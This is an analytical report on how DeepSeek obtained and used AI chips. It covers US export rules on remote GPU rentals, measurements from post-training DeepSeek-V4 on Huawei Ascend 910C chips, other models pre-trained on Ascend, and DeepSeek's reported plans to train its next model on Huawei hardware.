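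The Commerce Department has since restricted the practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. BIS decides on applications case by case. The rule also covers data centres that take on such customers after receiving their chips. Centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue, or they risk losing access to further exports. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

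According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in one data centre or in several that operate as a unit. At 36,000 TPP each, 333 B200s reach that limit, and a cluster of 3,000 has nine times that much. A developer that stayed below the limit would need about 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro instead of seven weeks. Renting chips in several unconnected centres would not solve this, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data at every step, and ordinary internet links are far too slow for that at V4's scale.

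BIS also tightened sales to the countries where much of this renting took place. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the seller meets reporting requirements. BIS chose these five countries because it sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere, so the measure is also relevant to smuggling.

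The legality of earlier rentals is disputed. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", while Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about data centres that served Chinese companies before it took effect "contestable". The firm advises companies that build and supply data centres, who would benefit from the more lenient reading. But BIS also describes these restrictions as new, and it would have had little need for them if the old rules had clearly forbidden large rentals. If DeepSeek rented Blackwells in 2025 or early 2026, it was probably within the law as most companies understood it.

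DeepSeek bought its H800s, and its parent bought its A100s, before exports of those chips to China were banned. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* dates the rule that tightened the technical limits to 17 November 2023. Chinese companies could legally keep using chips they had already bought. But Nvidia introduced Blackwell in March 2024, after the stricter limits took effect, so no Chinese company can have a legal stockpile of Blackwells from before the ban. Chips bought before the ban could explain V4 only if DeepSeek created the weights on Blackwell and then trained them on older chips.

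| Route | Status under US rules during V4's development | Status since 19 November 2026 | Could explain the Blackwell traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling into China | Illegal | Illegal | Yes |
| Purchase by an overseas subsidiary | Needed a licence, though many companies were unsure | Needs a licence | Yes |
| Renting abroad | Generally thought legal | Data centre needs a licence above 12 million TPP | Yes |
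| Stock from before a ban | Legal | Legal | No, because none existed |

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AFP that Chinese developers still train on cutting-edge Nvidia chips, which may be smuggled or located abroad. In DeepSeek's case, the people who claim to know say the chips were smuggled. The fingerprint study makes them more credible, because they named the right generation of chip eleven months before anyone published technical evidence of it. They could still be wrong about how DeepSeek got the chips.

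### Action against DeepSeek

The US government could punish DeepSeek without proving smuggling in court. The Commerce Department can add a foreign company to the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. As of June 2026, the department had held off on listing DeepSeek, reportedly to avoid a quarrel with Beijing, even though an administration official had accused the company four months earlier. The diplomatic motive is enough to explain the delay, though the evidence could also have been weaker than the official implied.

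*Blame Game Unfolds in Nvidia’s Alleged Spy Scandal* (Yildirim, 2026) describes a similar disagreement in a separate case, over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that several departments wanted to list. In DeepSeek's case, the administration also had yet to decide whether to let the company buy H200s. The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells declined to tell Reuters how the allegation would affect that decision.

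## Post-training DeepSeek-V4 on a thousand Huawei chips

DeepSeek has not published any measurements from its attempts to train on Huawei chips. The closest available data comes from a Shenzhen team that further trained the finished V4 models on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In June 2026 the city government announced that the team had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 of these chips. In July the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, which led the project, published detailed measurements in *SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

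With an open-source training recipe, V4-Pro ran at an MFU of only 11.67% on the 910C. Tuning raised this to 34.22%, not far below the 39% DeepSeek achieved with V3 on Nvidia's H800. Huawei's chips can therefore train DeepSeek's architecture at a reasonable speed, but the tuning came after V4's release and well after the failed runs of 2025.

### The announcement in June

The Shenzhen government announced the result on 5 June, six weeks after DeepSeek released V4. Besides the institute, the team included Huawei, a big-data research institute in the city and the local campus of Harbin Institute of Technology, according to Feng. The team did full-parameter post-training, updating all 1.6 trillion parameters. A common, less demanding method freezes the model and trains a small add-on, so the chips don't have to store gradients for the frozen parameters.

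Tom's Hardware objected that the announcement gave no benchmarks, duration, measure of efficiency or comparison with Nvidia chips, and called it another in "a series of dubious claims" from the Chinese state. DeepSeek had not commented.

An efficiency figure did exist. On the day of the announcement, 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, put the MFU above 30%. Four days later, the technology outlet 快科技's *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026) gave a final MFU of 34.9%, more than 1,500 training steps and 27 seconds per step. These figures imply a short run:

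*1,500 steps × 27 seconds ≈ 11 hours*

Yet 快科技 describes several days of continuous training. The team may have counted slower steps from before the tuning, or paused the job between stages. At an MFU of 11.67%, the same 1,500 steps would have taken about 34 hours.

In a statement carried by 新浪财经's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级AI大模型* (2026), the city contrasted inference with training all of a model's parameters from scratch, and concluded that Chinese chips can already train top models. But the team started from DeepSeek's finished weights. If 1,000 chips ran for 11 hours at the reported MFU, they performed about 1.1 × 10²² operations, roughly 0.1% of what V4-Pro's pre-training took.

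### Where the time went

V4-Pro is far too large for one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once, each of which creates its own traffic between chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips each hold a slice of the same matrix and add up their partial results. In data parallelism, groups of chips process different text and combine their gradients. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips.

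Li and colleagues recorded what the chips did during one training step. Communication took 52.2% of the time:

| Type of parallelism | What the chips exchange | Share of communication time | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor and data | Partial results, gradients and parameters | 48.4% | 25.2% |
| Pipeline | Results passed between groups of layers | 36.7% | 19.2% |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to experts and back | 14.5% | 7.6% |

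The low figure for experts is surprising, because DeepSeek designed V4's communication scheme to hide this traffic. The Shenzhen team used Huawei's CloudMatrix384 supernode, whose fast links kept the overhead low. That weakens the 2025 complaint about slow links, at least for this system. But DeepSeek may have had older servers, and the test provides little evidence about traffic between supernodes.

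A shortage of memory caused much of the remaining communication. Li and colleagues report 64 GB per NPU. Since a 910C has 128 GB, each NPU is probably half of a chip, which the software treats as a separate device. To fit V4-Pro into 64 GB per NPU, a simple setup has to split matrices into about four slices, and the devices then have to combine their partial results repeatedly.

Chips spent part of the pipeline's share of communication time waiting for data. A group of chips can't start on a piece of text until the previous group has finished with it, and some groups had more work than others. The recording counts this waiting as communication, but faster links alone would not have removed it.

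### Why irregular memory access is slow on Ascend

In an attention layer, each token draws on information from earlier tokens. V4 reduces this work through sparse attention, in which a small component called an indexer selects the most relevant blocks of earlier text and the model reads only those. On the 910C, the sparse attention kernels took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, more than ordinary matrix multiplication and the experts' multiplication combined.

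The slowest kernel, which computes gradients for sparse attention, took 16.86% alone. While it ran, the chips' vector arithmetic units were active only about 9.5% of the time. During the main matrix multiplications, the chips' matrix units were active 85% to 95% of the time.

The 910C is a SIMD (single instruction, multiple data) processor, so one instruction performs the same operation on a whole row of numbers. Before the arithmetic starts, separate copying engines have to move those numbers from main memory into a small buffer beside the arithmetic units. The programmer schedules these copies explicitly. The numbers in an ordinary matrix lie next to each other, and the order in which they are needed is known in advance, so the engines can fetch the next block while the arithmetic units work on the current one.

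Sparse attention breaks this pattern. The model chooses the blocks only during the computation, and they are scattered in memory. The kernel has to calculate each address, fetch many small pieces and assemble them in the buffer. When it computes gradients, it also has to send each contribution back to where the data came from. The arithmetic units wait while the kernel moves this data.

An Nvidia GPU is better suited to this kind of work because it runs thousands of threads that can each read from a different address. While some threads wait for data, it runs others. Huawei can design its own Pangu models to avoid Ascend's weaknesses, but the Shenzhen team had to use V4's existing architecture.

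The original kernel fetched the blocks anew for every token. Much of this was unnecessary, because neighbouring tokens use almost the same blocks. With 1,024 blocks per token, two neighbours' selections differed by about one block. The improved kernel handles several tokens together, reads the relevant stretch of memory in order and masks out the blocks each token doesn't use. It does some extra arithmetic but moves much less data.

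This made the gradient kernel 1.21 to 1.24 times as fast, which saves only about 3% of the computing time in a step. The forward kernel became 9% to 23% faster. Sparse attention still suited the chip poorly, even after the team removed an obvious inefficiency.

### What the tuning gained

Li and colleagues tuned the division of work between chips, the cooperation between the NPUs and the servers' ordinary processors, and the kernels.

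They first reduced the number of slices by using two-way instead of four-way tensor parallelism in the attention layers and keeping each expert's matrices whole. The chips therefore exchanged partial results less often and multiplied larger matrices, which is more efficient.

To reduce waiting in the pipeline, the team gave each group of chips several smaller, separate pieces of the model instead of one continuous piece. Work then reaches the last group sooner. In the standard analysis of this method, with *p* groups, *m* small batches per step and *v* pieces per group:

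*idle time ÷ useful time ≈ (p − 1) ÷ (v × m)*

The team used eight groups. If there were 32 small batches, for example, the chips' idle time would equal 22% of their working time. Two pieces per group would halve this to 11%.

The DualPipe schedule that helped DeepSeek train V3 on Nvidia chips would have helped little on Huawei's. Its main benefit is to hide expert traffic, which wasn't the bottleneck here. A newer variant would also have needed more memory, because it keeps two parts of the model on each device, and memory use already peaked at 52 to 55 GB out of 64.

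Before each exchange of tokens, the chips must wait briefly for a count of how many tokens each expert will receive. The team also used this wait to compute the output of V4's shared expert, which processes every token and so doesn't need the counts.

The team also freed NPU memory. It adjusted V4-Pro's parameters with AdamW, a widely used method that keeps three extra 32-bit numbers for each parameter, or about 19 terabytes for 1.6 trillion parameters. The team moved these numbers to the servers' ordinary memory and streamed them back in portions. While an NPU updates one portion, the next arrives and the previous one leaves, so the transfers add little time.

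Many of the kernel improvements came from combining small operations. The original software launched more than 200,000 kernels per step, and most of them only moved or converted data. Each kernel wrote its result to main memory, and the next had to read it back. The team replaced seven chains of these kernels with combined kernels that keep intermediate results in the chip's buffer, which cut their total time from 10.2 seconds per step to 3.5. The largest speedup was in the forward pass of SwiGLU, the operation whose values DeepSeek had limited to prevent loss spikes, which ran almost nine times as fast.

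Some of the waste had nothing to do with the chip. One early conversion from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers doubled the data that one part of the model had to move. After the team removed it, the time spent on conversions in that part fell from about 410 milliseconds per step to 14.

For difficult kernels, the team built AuraKernel, an AI agent that rewrites Ascend code. AuraKernel first uses a mathematical model of the chip to choose how to split the data into blocks. It then repeatedly edits the kernel, compiles it, checks its results and times it on real hardware, keeping only changes that make the kernel at least 2% faster. In one campaign, it made 14 simpler kernels twice as fast on average. It also produced the sparse-attention improvements.

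Such agents could reduce one of CANN's main disadvantages, which is that few engineers know it well. 快科技 reports that the team got V4-Pro training stably within a month.

The kernel changes probably explain only a small part of the gain in MFU. The combined kernels saved 6.7 of the roughly 78 seconds of device time in the recorded step, and the faster attention kernels saved perhaps another one or two. That is about a tenth, whereas MFU almost tripled. Most of the improvement must have come from less communication and waiting, and from more efficient use of memory.

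Li and colleagues chose the baseline themselves, and a weak baseline makes the improvement look larger. The final MFU is therefore better evidence about Huawei's chips than the improvement factor of 2.93. The baseline is still a useful guide to what a developer could expect from public software without months of specialist work.

### How stable the training was

Li and colleagues tested stability on the smaller V4-Flash. The test ran for 800 steps on eight servers with 128 NPUs (probably 64 whole chips). Each step processed at most 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so the test covered no more than 840 million tokens. DeepSeek had pre-trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens.

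The job finished without skipping a step or producing a NaN ("not a number"), the result of an invalid calculation, which can spread through a model and ruin it. The loss fell steadily, then levelled off at about 0.08. 快科技 reports that the June run on V4-Pro also had no skipped steps or NaNs and ended with a loss of about 0.21.

These results are good evidence of numerical stability but poor evidence of reliable hardware, because a job that crashes and resumes from a checkpoint can also reach its last step without a NaN. The team did not publish how long the V4-Flash test ran or how many hardware failures it had.

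Both runs were also short. Even at an MFU of 10%, the V4-Flash test would have taken less than four hours. If each chip failed once a year on average, about five times as often as the chips in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, a group of 64 would still run for 137 hours between failures, so the test would very likely have finished without one. At that rate, 1,000 chips would have a failure about every nine hours, and an 11-hour run would have a 28% chance of avoiding one. A pre-training run of several weeks on thousands of chips would expose problems that these runs could easily miss.

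Starting from a finished model also avoids some of the difficulty. V4's loss spikes occurred in pre-training, when the parameters were still changing a lot. The Shenzhen team used very small learning rates, which limit how much each step can change the parameters. It also did no reinforcement learning, an important part of DeepSeek's own post-training.

The team's benchmarks show that the chips computed useful gradients. The team trained the models for operations research, the mathematics of planning problems such as scheduling and transport. V4-Pro's average score on four tests in this field rose from 70.2% to 77.3%. Its general abilities mostly held up, and its score on AIME 2025, a 30-problem mathematics competition, rose from 21 to 26. Frequent silent errors in the hardware would probably have damaged the model.

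These results supply the benchmarks that Tom's Hardware said the announcement lacked. But the team did not repeat the training on Nvidia chips, so nobody can tell whether the same data would have produced a better model there. Huawei also took part in the project, so the measurements are not an independent test of its chips.

### How long V4-Pro's pre-training would take

The two MFU figures make it possible to estimate how long Huawei's chips would need for V4-Pro's pre-training. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* gives the 910C a peak speed of 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With 10,000 chips and the usual estimate of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations:

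*untuned: 9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 7.52 × 10¹⁴ × 0.1167) ≈ 11.1 million seconds, or 128 days*

*tuned: 9.7 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 7.52 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3422) ≈ 3.8 million seconds, or 44 days*

| Chip and software | MFU | Useful speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | V4-Pro's pre-training on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, open-source recipe | 11.67% | 88 | 128 days |
| Ascend 910C, after tuning | 34.22% | 257 | 44 days |
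| H800, at the MFU DeepSeek reached with V3 | 39% | 386 | 29 days |

At these speeds, three tuned 910Cs do the work of two H800s. A cluster of 1,000 chips, the size in the June announcement, would need more than 14 months for V4-Pro even after tuning.

The estimate assumes that pre-training would reach the same MFU as post-training. This is plausible for the arithmetic, because part of the team's work was continued pre-training, in which a finished model learns to predict more text. Each step involves the same kinds of computation as in the original pre-training.

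Scale is a greater concern. A cluster of 10,000 chips would span 27 supernodes of up to 384 chips each, and the chips would have to pool gradients over the slower network between supernodes. DeepSeek also pre-trained V4 mostly with Muon, which requires more communication than AdamW. Both differences would probably lower the MFU. Crashes would also lengthen the run. If failures and restarts took up a fifth of the time, the tuned run would take 55 days instead of 44.

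The untuned figure is more relevant to the failures of 2025, though it doesn't measure what DeepSeek experienced. DeepSeek's engineers might have tuned their software better than the public recipe, or they might have had older chips and less mature tools. But if they got an MFU near 12%, even a run without crashes would have taken more than four times as long as on the same number of H800s. Low speed alone could then explain the "unacceptable" results that the Journal's sources described.

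## Models trained from scratch on Huawei chips

Other developers have pre-trained large language models on Ascend chips. Huawei reported doing so in April and May 2025, around the time DeepSeek was struggling with R2. In November 2026 the state-owned operator China Telecom published a model it had pre-trained on thousands of 910Cs. The R2 failure therefore doesn't show that Ascend chips can't be used for pre-training, though nearly all the evidence for these successes comes from the developers themselves.

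| Model | Developer and date | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, for comparison | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 H800s | 39% |
| Pangu Ultra | Huawei, April 2025 | 135 billion (all) | 13.2 trillion | 8,192 Ascend NPUs | Over 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Huawei, May 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | Not disclosed | About 6,000 Ascend NPUs | 30% |
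| Xing4.1-Preview | China Telecom, November 2026 | 285 billion (17 billion) | Not disclosed | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Not disclosed |

### Pangu Ultra MoE

Pangu Ultra MoE is the model in Huawei's Pangu family that most resembles DeepSeek's models. Huawei described its training in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025). In Huawei's tests, the model roughly matched DeepSeek's R1, scoring 81.3% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, against R1's 79.8%, and 64.3% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, against R1's 65.9%.

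Huawei's engineers chose the model's shape to suit the Ascend 910B. They wrote a simulator that predicts how long a training step will take from the chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links, and used it to compare about 10,000 designs. It predicted 15.5 seconds for a step that took 17.2 on the real cluster. The design they chose has 61 layers and 256 experts per layer, and represents each token as a list of 7,680 numbers. Fewer, wider layers suit the 910B because its arithmetic speed is high relative to its memory and links. The engineers also favoured dimensions that are multiples of 256, which divide evenly into the 16-by-16 blocks that the chip's matrix unit multiplies.

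This tailoring probably mattered less than it seems. DeepSeek-V3 also has 61 layers and 256 experts and represents each token with 7,168 numbers, and a design with those dimensions was among the eight best in the simulator. Huawei says a narrower model loses 4% to 25% of its speed. DeepSeek designed V3 for Nvidia chips, so a model can suit Ascend reasonably well without being designed for it.

Huawei also reduced the time lost to communication. Software normally sends a copy of each token to each of its eight experts, often over the slow links between servers. Huawei split this exchange into two stages. The NPUs first share all tokens across the four groups that hold the experts, and then each server passes on only the tokens its own experts need. By Huawei's count, this cuts the traffic between servers from eight copies of each token to three. The engineers also overlapped the communication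 for one small batch with the computation for another, which hid 95% of the communication. They rejected DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule because it would have doubled the memory needed for the model's parameters.

To save more memory, the NPUs discarded some intermediate results after the forward pass and computed them again for the backward pass. Huawei limited this to selected operations because repeating whole layers would have added more computation. The NPUs moved other intermediate results to the servers' main memory and fetched them back before the backward pass used them.

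Experts also receive unequal numbers of tokens, so the other NPUs have to wait for the busiest one. Huawei's software predicted the load from recent steps and moved experts between NPUs to even it out, which raised MFU by a tenth.

Altogether, the tuning raised MFU from 18.9% to 30.0%. The servers' CPUs had been a major bottleneck because they could not always send work to the NPUs as fast as the NPUs finished it. Fixing this brought a gain of about 16%, as much as the memory changes did.

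The tuned system was still slow by Nvidia's standards. It processed 1.46 million tokens per second. At that speed, V3's training text would have taken:

*14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 1.46 million tokens per second ≈ 10.1 million seconds, or 117 days*

DeepSeek trained V3 in 54 days with about a third as many chips. Each Nvidia H800 therefore did the work of about six of Huawei's NPUs, on a model with nearly as many active parameters. Part of that advantage came from using FP8.

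### The dense model and its loss spikes

A month earlier, Huawei had described a different model in *Pangu Ultra* (2025). Pangu Ultra is dense, meaning that every token passes through all of its 135 billion parameters. The usual rule gives:

*6 × 135 billion × 13.2 trillion ≈ 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations*

That is three times as much as V3 and slightly more than V4-Pro, so by this measure Huawei had completed a pre-training run of V4-Pro's size a year before V4 came out. If each NPU was half as fast as a 910C, the run would have taken about 80 days at 50% MFU.

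Dense models are easier to run efficiently because they don't have to send data to experts on different chips. Huawei's model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of the chips' peak compute that the model uses, fell from over 50% to 30% when it moved from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek's.

Pangu Ultra was also hard to train because it has 94 layers, and very deep models are prone to loss spikes. Huawei's engineers found that a spike could permanently damage the model. They attributed the spikes to fluctuating gradients and changed the architecture.

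Each layer of a language model computes a result and adds it to a running list of numbers for each token. Over many layers, these additions can grow out of control. Huawei rescaled each result before adding it, with a starting size that depends on the number of layers *L*:

*starting size of each addition = c ÷ √L*

Here *c* is a constant, 0.283 for the attention steps. If the *L* additions are independent, their squares add up to *L* × *c*² ÷ *L* = *c*², so the total starts out the same size regardless of the model's depth.

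Huawei also started the parameters closer to zero. For a model of width *d* with *L* layers, it drew them from a distribution with a standard deviation of √(1/(2*dL*)). With *d* = 12,288 and *L* = 94, the standard deviation is 0.00066, about a ninth of the value under a common rule. Huawei reports that the two changes eliminated the spikes.

Neither remedy is specific to Ascend. Huawei has an interest in blaming the model rather than its chips, but DeepSeek also attributed V4's spikes to the model.

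### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025 a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building another model, Pangu Pro MoE, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had presented the model as its own in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). The group suspected upcycling, in which a developer turns a trained dense model into a mixture of experts and trains it further.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the parameters vary in four types of attention matrix in each layer, then compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in different models. The patterns in Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also showed strong similarities between models known to share an origin, including a Qwen mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had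 made by upcycling.

The result is suspicious but not conclusive. The comparison uses only one number per layer for each type of matrix, and different models can follow similar trends from their first layer to their last. The Pangu result stands out less against some pairs within the Qwen family, which reached about 0.9. Pangu Pro MoE also divides text into tokens differently from Qwen, and the accusers could explain this only by guessing that Huawei had replaced part of the model.

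Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge that month, saying it had not built the model by further training another company's model. It acknowledged that some of the code for basic components drew on open-source work, and said it had followed the licences.

If the accusation is true, Huawei started from a finished model, as the Shenzhen team later did with V4, and skipped the early part of pre-training, when the parameters change most. Huawei said it trained Pangu Pro MoE on 13 trillion tokens, which would still be a long run on Ascend chips. The greater damage would be to Huawei's credibility, because the other Pangu results also depend on Huawei's own account.

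The accusation does not extend to Pangu Ultra MoE. The model resembles V3, but its matrices have different dimensions, so Huawei could not simply have loaded DeepSeek's weights.

### Zhipu's image model and other claims

Zhipu trained its image generator GLM-Image on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers and MindSpore framework, an early success for a company other than Huawei, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026). *Refining Words in Pictures* reports that GLM-Image rendered English text correctly 95.2% of the time, close to Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2512 at 95.6% but behind ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 at 98.9%. It also reports a score of 84.8% on a test of how well pictures match complex descriptions, against about 88% for Qwen-Image and Seedream.

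GLM-Image is weak evidence about pre-training from scratch because Zhipu started the model's 9-billion-parameter language component from one of its older models. That component is also far smaller than DeepSeek's V3.

A much stronger claim is that Zhipu trained its language model GLM-5 using only Ascend chips. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about twice V3's training compute. *GLM-5*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, attributes the claim to Reuters but notes that Zhipu has not confirmed it. The claim is doubtful because Unemployment Labs found traces of Nvidia's Hopper chips in the newest Zhipu model it could read, and the story may have started with a statement about running, rather than training, GLM-5 on Chinese chips.

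Smaller examples are becoming common. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on Chinese chips, including GLM-Image, ModelBest's BitCPM-CANN and Meituan's LongCat-2.0-Preview. In October, *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) reported that its image and language model was trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend chips.

The Lumina team reported that it could leave most of the code unchanged when moving from Nvidia chips, because a compatibility layer redirected calls meant for CUDA. But it had to rebuild part of the attention code, which depended on a library that doesn't exist for Ascend. It also replaced the kernel for the experts, written in Triton for GPUs, with one based on Huawei's own matrix multiplication.

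### China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview

China Telecom has the best-documented case outside Huawei. In *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), its AI laboratory describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore. The company also published the weights of the model, Xing4.1-Preview, according to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026). Access to the weights makes the claim easier to test, because an Nvidia pattern in them, like the one in V4's, would be strong evidence against it.

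Huawei put the cluster at 8,192 NPUs in an announcement carried by 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026). If Huawei counted each half of a 910C as an NPU, as the Shenzhen team apparently did, the cluster had 4,096 whole chips.

Xing4.1-Preview has 285 billion parameters, about as many as V4-Flash's 284 billion. In the November rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark, it came third in coding with 73.3 points, 10 more than a July version of V4-Flash. It tied for third in agent tasks, 0.4 points behind the leaders. China Telecom did not disclose how many tokens it trained the model on. If it used 32 trillion, as V4-Flash did, training would have taken about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the same as V3 and a third as many as V4-Pro.

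Like Huawei, China Telecom adapted the model to the chip. The 910C is strong at matrix multiplication but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data from memory. The team therefore chose 45 layers with wide experts over 60 layers with narrow ones, which made training about 10% faster.

China Telecom also reduced traffic on the slow network between Ascend supernodes by dividing the parameters among the chips within each supernode, so that every supernode held a full copy. The chips gathered each layer's parameters just before using them and discarded them afterward. Only gradients had to cross the slower network, and most of that traffic could take place during the backward pass. This saved enough memory to avoid pipeline parallelism and the waiting it causes. In a test on 1,024 NPUs, the time per step fell from 36.4 seconds to 31.8.

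The other problem was the Muon optimizer, which needs whole matrices, but each chip holds only slices. In a simple setup, every chip with a slice assembles the full matrix and repeats the same calculation. China Telecom assigned each matrix to one chip, which does the calculation once and sends back the slices. This cut the step to 28.9 seconds.

Some problems became serious only at full scale. If a server's ordinary processor is busy with background tasks, it may send work to its AI chips late, and thousands of chips can be left waiting for one. China Telecom reserved processor cores for training and moved other tasks elsewhere. This raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips but by 5–10% on 8,192, so a trial on a few servers could easily have missed the problem.

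China Telecom does not say how long the run took or how often hardware failures interrupted it. Its results show that the 910C can train a competitive model, but not how reliably or cheaply.

### How these runs differed from DeepSeek's

Experience with Ascend is the best-documented difference. Huawei's Pangu team had access to the people who made the chip and its software. China Telecom had trained several generations of models before Xing 4, including those described in *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), and had long invested in Ascend and MindSpore. DeepSeek had built its training software around Nvidia's chips. But Huawei's engineers also helped DeepSeek, so expert support alone was not enough.

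DeepSeek also had less than five months between R1's release and R2's planned launch. The later successes and improving tools make it plausible that more time would have saved the run, but this is an inference. In September 2026 Huawei published its code for pre-training and post-training openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Developers can now start from working code that DeepSeek did not have in 2025.

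Tailoring the model's design to the chip is a weaker explanation. Huawei and China Telecom both document such designs, but the gains they report are too small to turn a failed run into a successful one. R2 could still have contained a new component that ran badly on Ascend, as V4's sparse attention later did for the Shenzhen team, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows R2's architecture.

Smaller workloads alone do not explain why the others succeeded. GLM-Image was a small job, but Pangu Ultra took more computing to train than V4-Pro. DeepSeek has not disclosed how large R2 was meant to be or how many Ascend chips it had.

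Huawei and DeepSeek may also have judged the chips by different standards. Huawei needed to prove that its chips could train a large model, and could accept a slow run to do so. Shan and Patel argue that, despite Pangu, Huawei still lacks a frontier lab to demonstrate its chips. DeepSeek had a deadline and could fall back on Nvidia chips. If Ascend NPUs had trained R2 at the speed Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE, DeepSeek would have needed about six of them to replace each H800.

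## DeepSeek's plan to train its next model on Huawei chips

On 3 November 2026 the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek plans to pre-train V5, its next flagship model, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Two months earlier, Bloomberg had reported that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest chips but did not plan to train on them. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The chips belong to the Ascend 950 series, which removes some of the obstacles DeepSeek met in 2025, but Huawei can't make nearly enough of them.

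### The reports from May to November

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors online for almost four hours. DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan, its first outside funding, and Liang put up 40% of it himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. A transcript leaked in July. 李 and 温 (2026) got no answers to their questions from DeepSeek, but they report in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* that institutions that had invested in the company confirmed the transcript was genuine.

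Liang told the investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He said it was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. He also said the ecosystem for domestic chips was fine and production capacity was the bottleneck, according to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). TechNews 科技新報's *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026) adds that he saw a historic window for replacing foreign chips. Liang had reason to sound confident because he was raising money, but he was also well placed to know why R2's training had failed, and a year later he blamed supply rather than software.

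On 30 July Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek would build its own one-gigawatt data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026). In early September Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips there and run its models on them, according to the translation in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026). Huawei designed this version of the 950 for training and for generating text, but one source said that DeepSeek did not currently intend to train on the chips. Bloomberg added that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relied on Nvidia for training, which agrees with the accounts of 2025. DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg, and Huawei had no immediate comment.

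The 160,000 chips would fill only part of the site, according to 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026). The site's one-gigawatt power supply supports this, since it works out to more than 6 kilowatts per chip, several times what a chip and its share of the server and cooling normally draw.

Also in September, The Information reported that Liang had told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority. He expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

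On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the software libraries it had already published for Nvidia chips. They include DeepGEMM for matrix multiplication, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for the traffic between experts, according to 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026). Huawei opened its low-level instructions so that the TileLang compiler could use them, and the two companies jointly specified a supernode and its network. The release is the easiest event in this sequence to verify because anyone can download the code. DeepSeek could have left more of this work to Huawei if it only wanted to serve its models on Ascend.

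In October, *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei's AI Chips* in The Information reported, again citing two people, that DeepSeek was helping to shape the design of Huawei's future AI chips. *DeepSeek-Huawei chip co-design could shift AI training away from Nvidia* (Hess, 2026) notes that the relationship is reportedly closer than is usual between a supplier and a customer. Chip designs take years to reach production, so this advice probably came too late to change the 950DT, but it could affect the chips Huawei plans for 2028 and later.

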